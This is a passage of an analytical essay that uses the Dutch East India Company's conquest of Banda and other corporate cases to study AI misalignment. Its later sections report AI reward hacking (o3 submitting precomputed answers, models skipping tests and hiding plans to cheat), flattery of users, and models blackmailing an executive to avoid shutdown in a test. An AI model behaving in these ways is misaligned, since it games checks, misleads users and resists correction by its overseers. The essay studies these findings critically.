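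Soldiers, sailors and townspeople then turned on the Chinese residents inside the walls, most of whom had taken no part in the revolt. They burned houses and killed prisoners and hospital patients. Estimates of the dead usually range from 5,000 to 10,000. Historians disagree about how much of the violence Governor-General Adriaan Valckenier ordered and how much he merely allowed. The killings damaged the sugar industry and led to a wider war on Java. The company later arrested Valckenier, and he died in prison before his trial ended.

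### A harmful objective, faithfully pursued

The simplest explanation for Banda is that the directors wanted a monopoly and their officers got it for them. The company kept this goal under four governors-general between the first written instruction and the conquest. Brouwer's advice of 1612 and the directors' letter of 1614 both came before Coen had much influence. *History Banda Islands*, from the Dutch maritime museum (Het Scheepvaartmuseum), describes 1621 as the final scene of a step-by-step conquest. Marjolein van Pagee, interviewed in Histori Bersama's *Banda*, says that Coen and other administrators had long discussed in their letters what to do with the Bandanese.

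Most of the company's other officers seem to have shared the goal, though they might have pursued it differently. Laurens Reael, Coen's predecessor, opposed a strict clove monopoly because it would antagonise the sultan of Ternate, an important ally. But Van Ittersum argues that Reael and Coen had very similar ideas about Banda. Artus Gijsels, an officer on Ambon, condemned the company for driving away Asian traders. He wrote that the price of rice there had risen from 20 reals (Spanish silver coins) or less to 50 or 60, and that God does not bless "such usury". Yet Mostert points out that Gijsels thought the war against the Bandanese was necessary.

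An AI system that behaved like this would be pursuing a wrongly specified goal. Its developers might, for example, tell it to control a market and forget to tell it not to starve people. The Seventeen, however, are more like Korinek and Balwit's Mark, who knew about the harm and carried on. They had discussed killing and expelling people in advance, and they employed Coen again after he had done it.

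The clove policy is a better example of a badly chosen goal. Control of the supply was a proxy objective, meant to produce profit. De Vlaming pursued control even when there were too few cloves to sell, while Maatsuyker asked whether control would still be profitable. The company went on cutting down trees for more than a century, even though Maatsuyker could see the difference between control and profit.

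### Officers who went further than their orders

Another explanation is that men like Coen exceeded or bent their instructions. This is most plausible in the company's dealings with the English. In 1617 Coen urged the directors to declare open war on them. After the peace of 1619, he accepted that the English had a right to a third of the spices, but only if they paid their share of the cost of defending the islands. In 1622 an official on Banda told Coen he had made the expenses look as high, and the income as low, as possible. The English merchants couldn't pay. An AI system that followed the wording of an instruction but defeated its purpose would be failing in a similar way.

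What happened on Banda also provides some evidence for this explanation. Coen executed leaders who had already surrendered, and some Dutch officials were appalled. Van Ittersum cites two reports from 1622 that criticised the beheadings and the treatment of Bandanese prisoners. One warned that the events could bring the company a lot of bad press. But the directors themselves had suggested killing the leading inhabitants. Coen's independence may explain the torture and the broken promises, but it doesn't explain why he was there with an army.

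The directors also helped decide which officers had this freedom. They chose Coen over Reael in 1617, when they already knew Coen's views. Steven van der Hagen, the governor of Ambon, told them the people there would rather be rid of the Dutch than of the Asian traders, but he had to carry out the policy anyway. Van der Hagen and Reael left in 1619 and Gijsels in 1620, so the main critics of Coen's approach had gone before Coen attacked Banda.

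The massacre of 1740 fits this explanation better than the others, because the directors hadn't asked for it and it cost the company money. But it doesn't closely resemble an AI system departing from its instructions, because many of the killers were frightened or greedy townspeople who weren't carrying out company business.

### A weapon against Spain and Portugal

The Dutch state may simply have used the company to fight its enemies. The States General pushed the directors towards war from the start. The Republic's twelve-year truce with Spain ended in April 1621, while Coen was on Banda. The company needed its alliance with Ternate partly because both were fighting the Spanish.

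This is only part of the explanation. If it were all of it, the AI equivalent would be deliberate misuse, such as a government using an obedient system to attack a neighbour. But Spain and Portugal had no fort on Banda for the company to capture, and its main European rival there was England, which the States General wanted as an ally. The company also drove Asian merchants out of the clove islands, even when they weren't buying spices. Mostert explains that these merchants sold cloth for less than the company did and that their sales drained money from the region. The company therefore had a commercial reason to keep them out.

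The state's war explains why a trading company had an army, but not why it used that army against nutmeg growers. The directors' pursuit of a monopoly is the best explanation for what the company did on Banda, and disobedience is the weakest. The VOC is therefore weak evidence that a powerful agent will turn on the people who control it, but much better evidence that an agent may harm everyone else while serving those people well.

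### Who gained and who lost

The conquest of Banda was roughly aligned with what investors wanted, since generous dividends followed the nutmeg monopoly and ended their protests. It is harder to say whether the later campaigns against clove trees were worth the money.

The directors had the least to complain about, because they had wanted the monopoly since at least 1609 and they kept their seats. If they wanted milder methods, they didn't want them enough to end Coen's career.

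The Republic gained bases and an ally against Spain, but the company's aims could conflict with the Republic's. In 1619 the States General needed English friendship, but Coen resented having to share the spices with the English. In 1623 company officials on Ambon tried and executed most of the English merchants there for an alleged conspiracy, which caused a lasting quarrel between the two countries. Mostert, following the historian Adam Clulow, attributes the panic behind the trials partly to what had happened on Banda.

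No single answer fits all the company's employees. A few officers became rich and powerful. Van der Hagen had to enforce rules he thought were wrong. Some of the company's Japanese mercenaries fared far worse, because the officials on Ambon tried them with the English merchants and executed them.

For most of the people the company conquered, the misalignment was almost total. They lost their land, their freedom or their lives so that the company could control the price of a spice. The slaves it brought to Banda to replace them were in much the same position, though they had never fought the Dutch or signed a treaty with them. A few local leaders gained from siding with the company. On the island of Boano, near Hoamoal, it let one ally and his followers stay when it removed nearly everyone else.

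### Does the word hide the people responsible?

The conquest of Banda involved choices by people at the company. Brouwer recommended killing people who resisted, the directors discussed replacing the population, and Coen had prisoners tortured. Engineers usually call a system misaligned when it does something its makers didn't intend, so saying "the company was misaligned" may make the conquest sound like a malfunction, and it leaves out the people who made these choices.

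This is a serious objection, and it is right about careless uses of the word "misalignment." *Treaties, Trade and Violence* notes that scholars have called the conquest genocide, a term that describes what happened to the Bandanese more clearly. Nobody had promised them that the company would serve their interests, so it wasn't malfunctioning when it harmed them.

But misalignment, as Korinek and Balwit use the term, can be deliberate, and calling something misaligned leaves open whether anyone is to blame. Under List's account of group responsibility, we can also blame a company without excusing its members. We can say that the VOC's goals were harmful and still hold Coen responsible for the executions.

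Focusing on individuals can also hide other people who were responsible. Much of the Dutch debate about Banda has been about Coen's reputation. In the nineteenth century the archivist J. K. J. de Jonge called the conquest an "indelible bloodstain" on it. During the Nazi occupation of the Netherlands, two of Coen's admirers argued that the conquest was legitimate by the legal standards of his time. Van Ittersum points out that they ignored the Dutch accounts from the 1620s that condemned his cruelty. She also notes that Coen visited Banda only twice, twelve years apart, and that other senior officials helped make the policy. If we ask where the company's goal came from, we find that others were responsible besides Coen.

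"Misalignment" is therefore a reasonable word for the gap between the company's goals and the interests of the people it ruled, as long as we also say who chose the goals and who did the killing. It doesn't describe the relationship between Coen and the Seventeen well, because they agreed on the main point.

### Would a state have done the same?

States did similar things in the same region. The Portuguese crown's captains built a fort on Ternate in the 1520s at the sultan's invitation, and one of them soon held a sultan hostage there and executed some of the sultan's officials. In 1534 the Portuguese conquered nearby Jailolo and captured its sultan, who died in suspicious circumstances. They killed another sultan of Ternate in 1570. Mostert writes that Ternate's leaders at one point swore to destroy all their spice trees so that the Portuguese would have no reason to stay.

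The Portuguese did not depopulate Banda, but this may be because they were too weak. Ternate's forces besieged them in their fort for five years and expelled them in 1575. The English East India Company was a corporation too, but it didn't conquer Banda either, and it had less money and fewer ships than the VOC. So conduct seems to follow power at least as closely as it follows whether the actor was a company or a state.

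The corporate form could still have mattered by making the company more persistent. Once investors could no longer withdraw their capital, the directors could pursue a monopoly for decades and wait for it to pay. A king might have lost interest in nutmeg, or made peace with the islanders to free his troops for another war. But kings could be persistent too, and one company and a handful of Portuguese captains are too few cases to show whether the corporate form made a difference.

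When the company collapsed at the end of the eighteenth century, the Dutch state took over its territories and could have abolished the nutmeg plantations on Banda. According to Atlas of Mutual Heritage, the plantation system lasted until 1873, which suggests that the company's legal form wasn't essential to it.

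## By what mechanisms do corporations drift from human purposes, and do AI systems share them?

The corporate form can't fully explain what the VOC did, so it is more useful to look at the processes that lead organisations away from what people want, and to consider whether they also occur when developers train and use AI systems. Four good candidates are rewards for whatever is easiest to measure, instructions that don't cover every situation, influence over the people in charge, and competition that pushes everyone in a direction nobody chose.

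### Paying for what you can measure

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many employers pay a fixed wage instead of paying for results because most jobs combine several tasks, some of which are much harder to measure than others. If an employer pays a bonus for the measurable tasks, employees will take time away from the rest.

Suppose a bank clerk has ten units of effort to divide between opening accounts (m), which the bank can count, and giving customers good advice (u), which it can't. Her work is worth

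value = 2√m + 2√u

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on a task adds less value than the one before, so an even split is best. Five units on each task give 2√5 + 2√5, or about 8.9. If the bank pays her only for new accounts, she puts all ten units into them, and the total value falls by almost 30%, to 2√10, or about 6.3. The part of the value that the bank can see still rises by about 40%, from 4.5 to 6.3.

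A bonus might also make her work harder, but she would have to put in twenty units, twice as many as before, just to bring the value back to 8.9. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's cases, the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, however much effort goes into the measured one. They prove that the employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people don't mind doing a certain amount of work, so an employee on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer one task to another and will divide her time as her employer asks.

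Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for this in fast food. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running almost identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. A franchisee also gains if her restaurant becomes more valuable, so unlike a hired manager paid the same share of sales, she has a reason not to ruin its reputation to raise this month's sales.

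Executives at the American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with customers, but measured them by how many products each customer had. They gave branches sales quotas based on this measure, and staff who feared for their jobs opened accounts without asking the customers. By the time regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, it had identified about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised and had fired about 5,300 employees.

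The fake accounts earned the bank very little and cost it billions in later settlements, so the quota was a bad proxy even for profit. Profit is itself a proxy for what society wants from companies. *Risks of AI as Economic Agents* (Stray, 2025) quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that companies will go on delivering value "as measured by profit" until this mostly means manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. The Wells Fargo case supports only part of this forecast. It shows that people will chase a number after it has stopped tracking its purpose, but the bank's owners had good reason to abandon this quota.

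### Models that satisfy the score

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) mentions a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle, hitting the targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

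Recent models do this in more sophisticated ways. In *Detecting Misbehavior in Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI described a model that had to write code to pass a set of tests. The model found ways to make the program quit before the tests ran, or to skip them, and often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had hacked its reward in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks. One task was to write a faster program, but o3 instead found the correct answer, which the grading software had already computed, and submitted that. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, METR found hacking in under 1% of attempts. It suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the scoring code for the research tasks. If so, we should expect more hacking wherever a model understands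 how its developers will score it.

The bank clerk neglects part of her job, whereas o3 faked the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a human case similar to o3's, a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Neglect and fakery both occur because the reward depends on the score and only indirectly on the work. Corporations and AI systems share this mechanism more closely than the other three.

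These remedies work less well for AI systems. A fixed wage works for the clerk because she is willing to follow instructions without a bonus. But if developers give every attempt the same score, a model trained by reinforcement learning learns nothing. Developers can therefore only weaken the pressure from rewards, not remove it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for instance, that a self-driving car might need low rewards for speed so that the less reliable rewards for considerate driving still have some effect.

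Reward hacking may also spread to other behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks became more likely to sabotage AI safety research, though they had not been trained to do so. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the spread. People in companies who get used to faking one figure may likewise find it easier to fake others, but the experiment is better evidence about AI than this comparison is.

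### Gaps in the instructions

The clerk's employer knew that good advice mattered and couldn't measure it. Often the people giving the instructions haven't even thought of the thing that goes wrong. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every possible situation, and they generally accept that nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that AI developers can't write a complete reward either, for much the same reasons:

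| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | A hurricane destroys the peas that a farmer promised to deliver | A vase stands in the path of a robot that learned its job in an empty room |
| Covering it would cost too much | Lawyers ignore unlikely disputes | Engineers ignore rare cases |
| Nobody can enforce or implement it | A court can't verify what happened | No known training method can teach the goal |
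| People expect to know more later | The parties plan to renegotiate | The developers plan to revise the reward |

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If the reward doesn't account for a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, because she knows her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. Courts and social norms add unwritten terms to her contract.

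Courts and norms constrain companies too, but companies also have lawyers who look for gaps in the rules. In 1980 Apple set up a subsidiary in Ireland that it managed from California. American law generally based a company's tax residence on where it was registered, while Irish law based it on where the company was managed. Each rule made sense alone, but together they left the subsidiary resident in neither country. According to a 2013 US Senate inquiry, the subsidiary made $30 billion between 2009 and 2012 and paid no corporate income tax to any national government.

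Apple replied that it had paid all the tax it owed. The social norm that protects the vase did not protect the two treasuries, perhaps because few people in a tax department feel ashamed of following the law. Official institutions eventually filled the gap. Ireland changed its residence rules, and in 2024 the European Court of Justice upheld an order for Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion over the tax treatment of two related subsidiaries. The ruling came more than forty years after the first subsidiary was founded.

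The gaps therefore have very similar causes in companies and AI, but different things fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to work out what the relevant norms require, as the worker does. They don't think developers should build in one fixed set of values, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, if the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred.

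Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and these models can usually tell that they shouldn't break the vase. But knowing the norm may not be enough. METR asked o3 ten times whether its reward hacking was what the user would have wanted, and o3 said no every time. Unlike the human worker, o3 had no wage or reputation to lose.

Another idea from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent", which means letting the agent keep the profits so that she cares about everything that affects them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to Google's photo-tagging system, which labelled Black people as gorillas. If the system's reward had included the company's advertising revenue and bad publicity, it might have learned to avoid such insults. This kind of reward could make the system serve Google better, but it would leave out many of society's interests. Apple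 was already pursuing its own profits when it found the gap in the tax rules.

### The English East India Company and its overseers

An organisation with enough influence can change the rules that Apple had to work within. Like the VOC, the English East India Company had a charter to trade. In 1757 its army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Clive had conspired with one of the ruler's commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

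From 1767 the English East India Company paid the British government £400,000 a year. Company officials who came home rich from India bought seats in the House of Commons, and some MPs owned company stock. A minister who wanted to restrain the company therefore had to persuade colleagues who profited from it, and risk losing a payment the Treasury had come to expect.

In 1769 and 1770 a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population. Older estimates put the dead at ten million, though some historians think this is much too high. The English East India Company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, even though he believed at least a third of the inhabitants had died.

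Parliament intervened when the company ran out of money. After a credit crisis in 1772, the directors asked the government for help. In 1773 the government lent them £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general with a council for Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta, and banned officials from accepting presents. The Act required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about Bengal's revenues. It also doubled the amount of stock shareholders needed to vote, because rival factions had been dividing their shares among friends to create extra votes.

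The company's influence probably delayed these reforms and made them milder, but did not prevent them. Some of that influence did not serve the company. Returning officials spent their own fortunes, often to protect themselves from investigation, and fought each other and the directors for control. When the Commons investigated Clive in 1773, it ended by declaring that he had done his country great service. This was more a victory for Clive than for the company, which was close to bankruptcy.

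Parliament had power over the English East India Company largely because the company needed a loan. The VOC's shareholders had gained similar leverage in 1622, when the new West India Company needed their money. The people of Bengal had no such leverage, because the English company could take what it needed from them by force.

### Tobacco, oil and what overseers believe

A company can also protect itself by influencing what its overseers believe. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month, in an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, they disputed the evidence and promised to pay for research. An executive at one company, Brown & Williamson, later explained the strategy in a memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies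 had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Supran and colleagues compared the global warming forecasts that Exxon's scientists produced or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged most of them accurate. In public, however, the company emphasised how uncertain the science was.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the oil industry to illustrate the danger of a powerful system with the wrong objective. Like Wiener and Goetz, he treats corporations as machines with human parts, and he thinks the oil industry has so far outmanoeuvred the people trying to restrain it. The comparison is useful because the industry only had to delay a decision, which is much easier than understanding the climate better than its critics did. But many voters helped the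 industry, because they wanted cheap petrol and would have opposed a fuel tax whatever they believed about the climate.

OpenAI's 2025 experiment produced a somewhat similar result in a model. When researchers penalised the model for revealing plans to cheat in its written reasoning, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning the plans. Stray expects that AI agents running businesses for profit will likewise learn to hide fraud if their owners only punish the fraud they notice.

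Models can also influence their overseers by pleasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people too much. The company blamed this partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When users rate the answers they receive, a system can raise its score by pleasing them without giving better answers.

The most direct example is Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave models control of the email system at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was planning to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose him, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one version of the experiment. However, the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

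These findings match moderately well. The tobacco executives understood the threat to their business and planned a decades-long response. The model that hid its reasoning may not have planned anything, because training would favour attempts that didn't mention cheating whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The blackmailing models did reason about their overseer, but in a test that gave them an unusually strong incentive to blackmail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had earlier given a more general reason to expect such behaviour. A capable system that predicts people will rewrite its reward may withhold information from them, because the change would make it worse at achieving its current goal.

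### Competition without a culprit

In every case so far, somebody gave the wrong instruction or deceived an overseer. But harm can also come from many organisations that each behave reasonably. Stray gives the example of two online booksellers with automatic pricing. Each day, A sets its price at 90% of B's, to undercut it. B doesn't own a copy and plans to buy one from A if it gets an order, so it charges 130% of A's price. Together, these rules raise the price by 17% a day (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). A book that starts at $20 will cost over $2,200 after thirty days, although neither seller wanted this.

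Assad and colleagues (2020), whom Stray quotes, studied places in Germany with two competing petrol stations, some of which had apparently started using pricing software. Profit margins rose by 28% if both stations used it, but didn't change if only one did. Drivers paid more, though the stations' owners may never have agreed to raise prices or even discussed it.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines where this might lead. Technology companies develop software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make faster and better deals, so their competitors have to use it too. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web, which can eventually run without any human workers. People enjoy cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anybody is suffering.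 By the time people realise that the firms are working against their long-term interests, they are too dependent on the firms to stop them. The firms finally use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. The ending is the same each time, because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Aligning or shutting down a single company would likewise change little, so he suggests also reducing the competitive pressure.

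This argument doesn't require companies to be agents with minds of their own, and Critch explicitly avoids treating the competitive process as an agent. But it assumes that companies will keep producing more even when this no longer benefits their owners, which is puzzling if their AI managers do what the owners want. Shareholders don't want to run out of oxygen, and an obedient AI manager would presumably warn them.

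A defender of the story can answer that the owners will give up control in small steps. Suppose a board meets its AI manager every week to check the manager's decisions. A competitor that has stopped these meetings moves faster, so the board meets once a month instead, then once a year. The manager may even warn the board that its decisions will suit the owners less well, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board might prefer that they all slow down, but none wants to slow down alone.

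Critch's scenario matches corporate history well, because its mechanism is competition between companies, which AI would only speed up. But prices at the petrol stations rose modestly, and no market has yet removed people from the economy, so the scenario's ending is an extrapolation well beyond the corporate record.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as companies. People have some explicit control over these institutions, such as through voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on human participation. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, institutions will have less reason to look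 after people, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The same paper argues that the problem would spread from one institution to another. For example, voters might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that gain from replacing workers would spend some of their profits on persuading the government and the public to allow it.

The history of chartered companies supports only part of this. The VOC needed workers for its nutmeg groves and got them by enslaving people. The English East India Company depended on Bengal's farmers for tax revenue, but kept collecting taxes during a famine. So being needed doesn't protect people unless they can refuse to cooperate. Institutions seem to treat people who can refuse, such as investors and lenders, better. AI would therefore remove more protection from people who can now strike, quit or shop elsewhere than from those who never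 could.

The main objection is that people will remain in charge if AI systems do what their owners tell them. Shareholders, directors and politicians all want to keep their power. They could ask an AI adviser whether a proposed change would make them lose control, and reject it if so. Staying in charge doesn't have to be expensive either. An owner can let an AI manager run the business as ruthlessly as its competitors do, and keep only the decision about how to spend the proceeds.

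The usual reply is that companies that make even small concessions to human control will lose to competitors that don't. This might be true if control reduces a company's growth every year, but a one-time cost would do little harm. If one of two equal-sized companies loses a tenth of its value making its AI systems obedient, and then grows as fast as its rival, it will stay at 90% of the rival's size. But if control instead limits its growth to 10% a year while the rival grows by 12%, it will be 58% of the rival's size after thirty years and about a sixth after a century.

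I see no good evidence in corporate history about which kind of cost it would be.

The objection is also less reassuring than it seems, because if only the owners of AI systems keep their power, most people have lost control even though humanity as a whole has not.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That is doubtful if the losses are large, because mass unemployment caused by AI might lead to political unrest or leave companies without customers, and either could interrupt AI progress. The interruption might give people a chance to regain control, though it would be unpleasant.

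### Notorious companies are a selected sample

The cases of Wells Fargo, Apple, the English East India Company and the tobacco and oil companies are all famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often corporations drift from human purposes. act65's post lists the 2008 financial crisis, tobacco, fossil fuels and opioids, and concludes that these are the predictable results of pursuing profit. But it also praises ABB for installing electric car chargers and Patagonia for its environmental commitments, and both companies pursue profit too.

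A list of disasters can be misleading about their causes. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 companies caused a disaster, and that 90 of those 100 paid bonuses for hitting a narrow target. Suppose also that 8,910 of the 9,900 harmless companies paid the same kind of bonuses. Then 90 of the 9,000 companies with bonuses caused a disaster, and so did 10 of the 1,000 companies without them. Both rates are 1%, so the bonuses made no difference. Someone who studied only the disasters might still blame the bonuses, because they couldn't see how many harmless companies paid them too.

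A fair test would start with companies chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as harm and to whom, and include partnerships, cooperatives and state agencies for comparison. To support the argument about AI, they would need to find more harm where the mechanisms are stronger, for instance where bonuses are steeper or regulators depend more on the companies they regulate. If harm were common but unrelated to the strength of these mechanisms, we would still have reason to worry about companies, but we would learn little about AI.

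Dyck, Morse and Zingales come closer to this in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books carefully. By comparing how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, the researchers estimated that only about a third of fraud is normally detected. They concluded that around one in ten large listed American companies commits securities fraud in a given year, far more than the famous scandals would suggest. The estimate mainly measures how companies deceive investors, not how they harm anyone else.

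Researchers can study reward hacking directly in AI models. They can give a model the same task hundreds of times and count every failure, as METR did with o3, although they still have to choose the tasks. But they can't rerun the British Parliament's dealings with the East India Company, or test in a laboratory how a whole economy would respond to automated competitors. The corporate record is therefore most useful for studying influence over overseers and competition between institutions, where there are few cases and the selection problem is hardest to avoid.

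## Where does the comparison break down?

A company and an AI system could have the same bad objective and still differ greatly in how much damage they could do. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares companies with a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, one ability at a time. Some of the differences he lists are therefore predictions about future AI.

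### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts of it at once. Extra people help much less in Go. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the game in 2010, before software could beat the best players. The company could find its strongest player, but the rest of the staff couldn't help her much, and the world champion would beat her. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a crowd who chose their moves together over the internet.

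Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to show why numbers help so little here. Suppose everybody in a company suggests a strategy and the company picks the best one. If the quality of each suggestion follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of N suggestions has an average quality of

100 + 20 × a(N)

where a(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so the best suggestion averages 111, 150 and 165 respectively. (Miles reports 107, 125 and 135 from a simulation, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 11.) On either set of figures, the last 900 people add rather little.

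Miles thinks even this model overstates what companies can do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers have to recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. If an employee had suggested that move, a manager would probably have rejected it.

Groups of AI agents run into similar limits. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, giving single agents and groups the same tools and computing budget. The best groups did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depend on one another. Even when a second agent helps, the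 gain may be small. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), one agent completed 72.7% of a set of business tasks, while a pair that split planning from execution completed 74.8% at 43% higher cost.

AI developers can train a larger model, but a company can't hire somebody with a brain ten times the usual size. If larger models keep getting better at strategy, AI will be more dangerous than a company at strategic work, where companies gain least from their size.

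### Speed and self-improvement

Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to one thing. Posting a disk full of data has high throughput but also high latency. The VOC's fleets likewise carried enormous cargoes but delivered letters very slowly. Modern companies communicate faster, but they still can't think faster than the people in them. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why companies can be controlled, because it sometimes gives even governments time to react.

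But a company's slowness helps only if its overseers are faster. The Seventeen could respond only as fast as letters travelled, so Coen could fight a whole campaign before they heard that it had begun. People who supervise AI may be in the same position as those directors. If a system works a hundred times as fast as the person checking it, a one-hour delay gives it time to do more than twelve eight-hour days of that person's work. Speed therefore makes AI more dangerous than a company, unless the system has to wait for approval before it does anything serious.

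Companies are also bad at increasing their own intelligence. They can train staff and reorganise departments, but they can't redesign their employees' brains. Yudkowsky says that companies' attempts at self-improvement tend to produce bureaucracy instead of better executives. An AI system that could improve its own algorithms might use each improvement to find the next. How far this would go depends on how hard further improvements become to find, which we can't learn from the history of companies.

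### Rivals of equal strength

A company that wants to do something terrible has to contend with other companies, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and are often just as clever. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might face no such equals. If one AI project is two months ahead of the next and its system begins to improve itself quickly, that lead could become enormous.

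If many AI systems improve at about the same rate, each would have rivals, as companies do, and this difference disappears. But rivals protect only those whose interests they share. The VOC's English rivals won a share of Banda's spices for themselves, but the Bandanese had no comparable protector and were too weak to rival the VOC themselves. In Banda, the VOC was closer to the position Yudkowsky fears than modern companies usually are.

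### Parts that can refuse

A company needs people to carry out its plans, and people can refuse, go on strike, steal from their employer or talk to journalists. These people also share most human values, or at least most human needs. Yudkowsky points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who might object to being turned into paperclips.

The private interests of the people who run a company can also restrain it. Arbital gives the example of a company that could profit by having a rival's chief executive murdered. Much of the gain would go to people other than those who took the legal risk. An executive who might spend her life in prison has good reason to reject a plan that would enrich the shareholders.

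Large crimes are also hard to keep secret. If each of n employees has an independent probability p of exposing a plan, the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a plan involving 100 people has a 37% chance of staying secret, and one involving 500 people has less than a 1% chance. This calculation overstates the chance of exposure in real companies, because employees don't decide independently. Companies hire people who suit them, and new recruits learn what is normal by watching their colleagues.

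The conquest of Banda is a hard test for the whole argument, because people planned it and carried it out. Some people in the company had scruples. But when Lintgens sold his shares in protest, someone else bought them, and when the main internal critics left, the company kept the policy. The freedom to leave may even have made the company more ruthless, because the people who stayed objected less.

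The company could also give its worst work to people who were willing to do it. In May 1621, Japanese mercenaries executed the captive Bandanese leaders. The Dutch soldiers who had to watch returned to their quarters stunned and took no pleasure in the killings, but their revulsion doesn't seem to have saved anyone.

Exposure did not restrain the company either. The reports of 1622 criticised the executions, and the argument over the company's methods reached Dutch literature. Joost van den Vondel took a position on those methods in his poem on seafaring, according to the modern edition, *Twee zeevaart-gedichten* (1987). Exposure restrains a company only if somebody hears of the harm, objects to it and has the power to act. In this case, the States General thanked Coen, and the directors sent him back to Asia.

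Dishonest employees hindered the monopoly more than employees with troubled consciences did. Company staff at Bantam supplied spices to Chinese merchants, who sold them on to the company's Portuguese and English competitors. This made the company less effective but didn't help the people it had conquered.

Fear of prison could deter an offence only when the Dutch authorities cared about it. They cared about unpaid import duties, but nobody threatened Coen with prison over Banda. Valckenier did die in prison after the massacre in Batavia, so a governor-general could be jailed, but he was jailed only after thousands of people were dead.

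Individual temperament made some difference. A study of the company's wars, *Communication, administration and secrecy*, finds that the balance of power between the Seventeen and the governor-general depended partly on who held the office. Maatsuyker, governor-general from 1652 to 1678, often left decisions to the directors. He was still willing to use violence to protect the company's interests, so his restraint mainly benefited the directors.

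The company's reliance on human employees therefore protected people whom its officers feared, needed or regarded as their own, but it did little to protect the Bandanese. It may have prevented even worse plans, which nobody proposed because nobody would have carried them out, and such restraint would leave no trace in the archives. But the humanity that employees shared with the Bandanese clearly did not prevent the destruction of a whole society.

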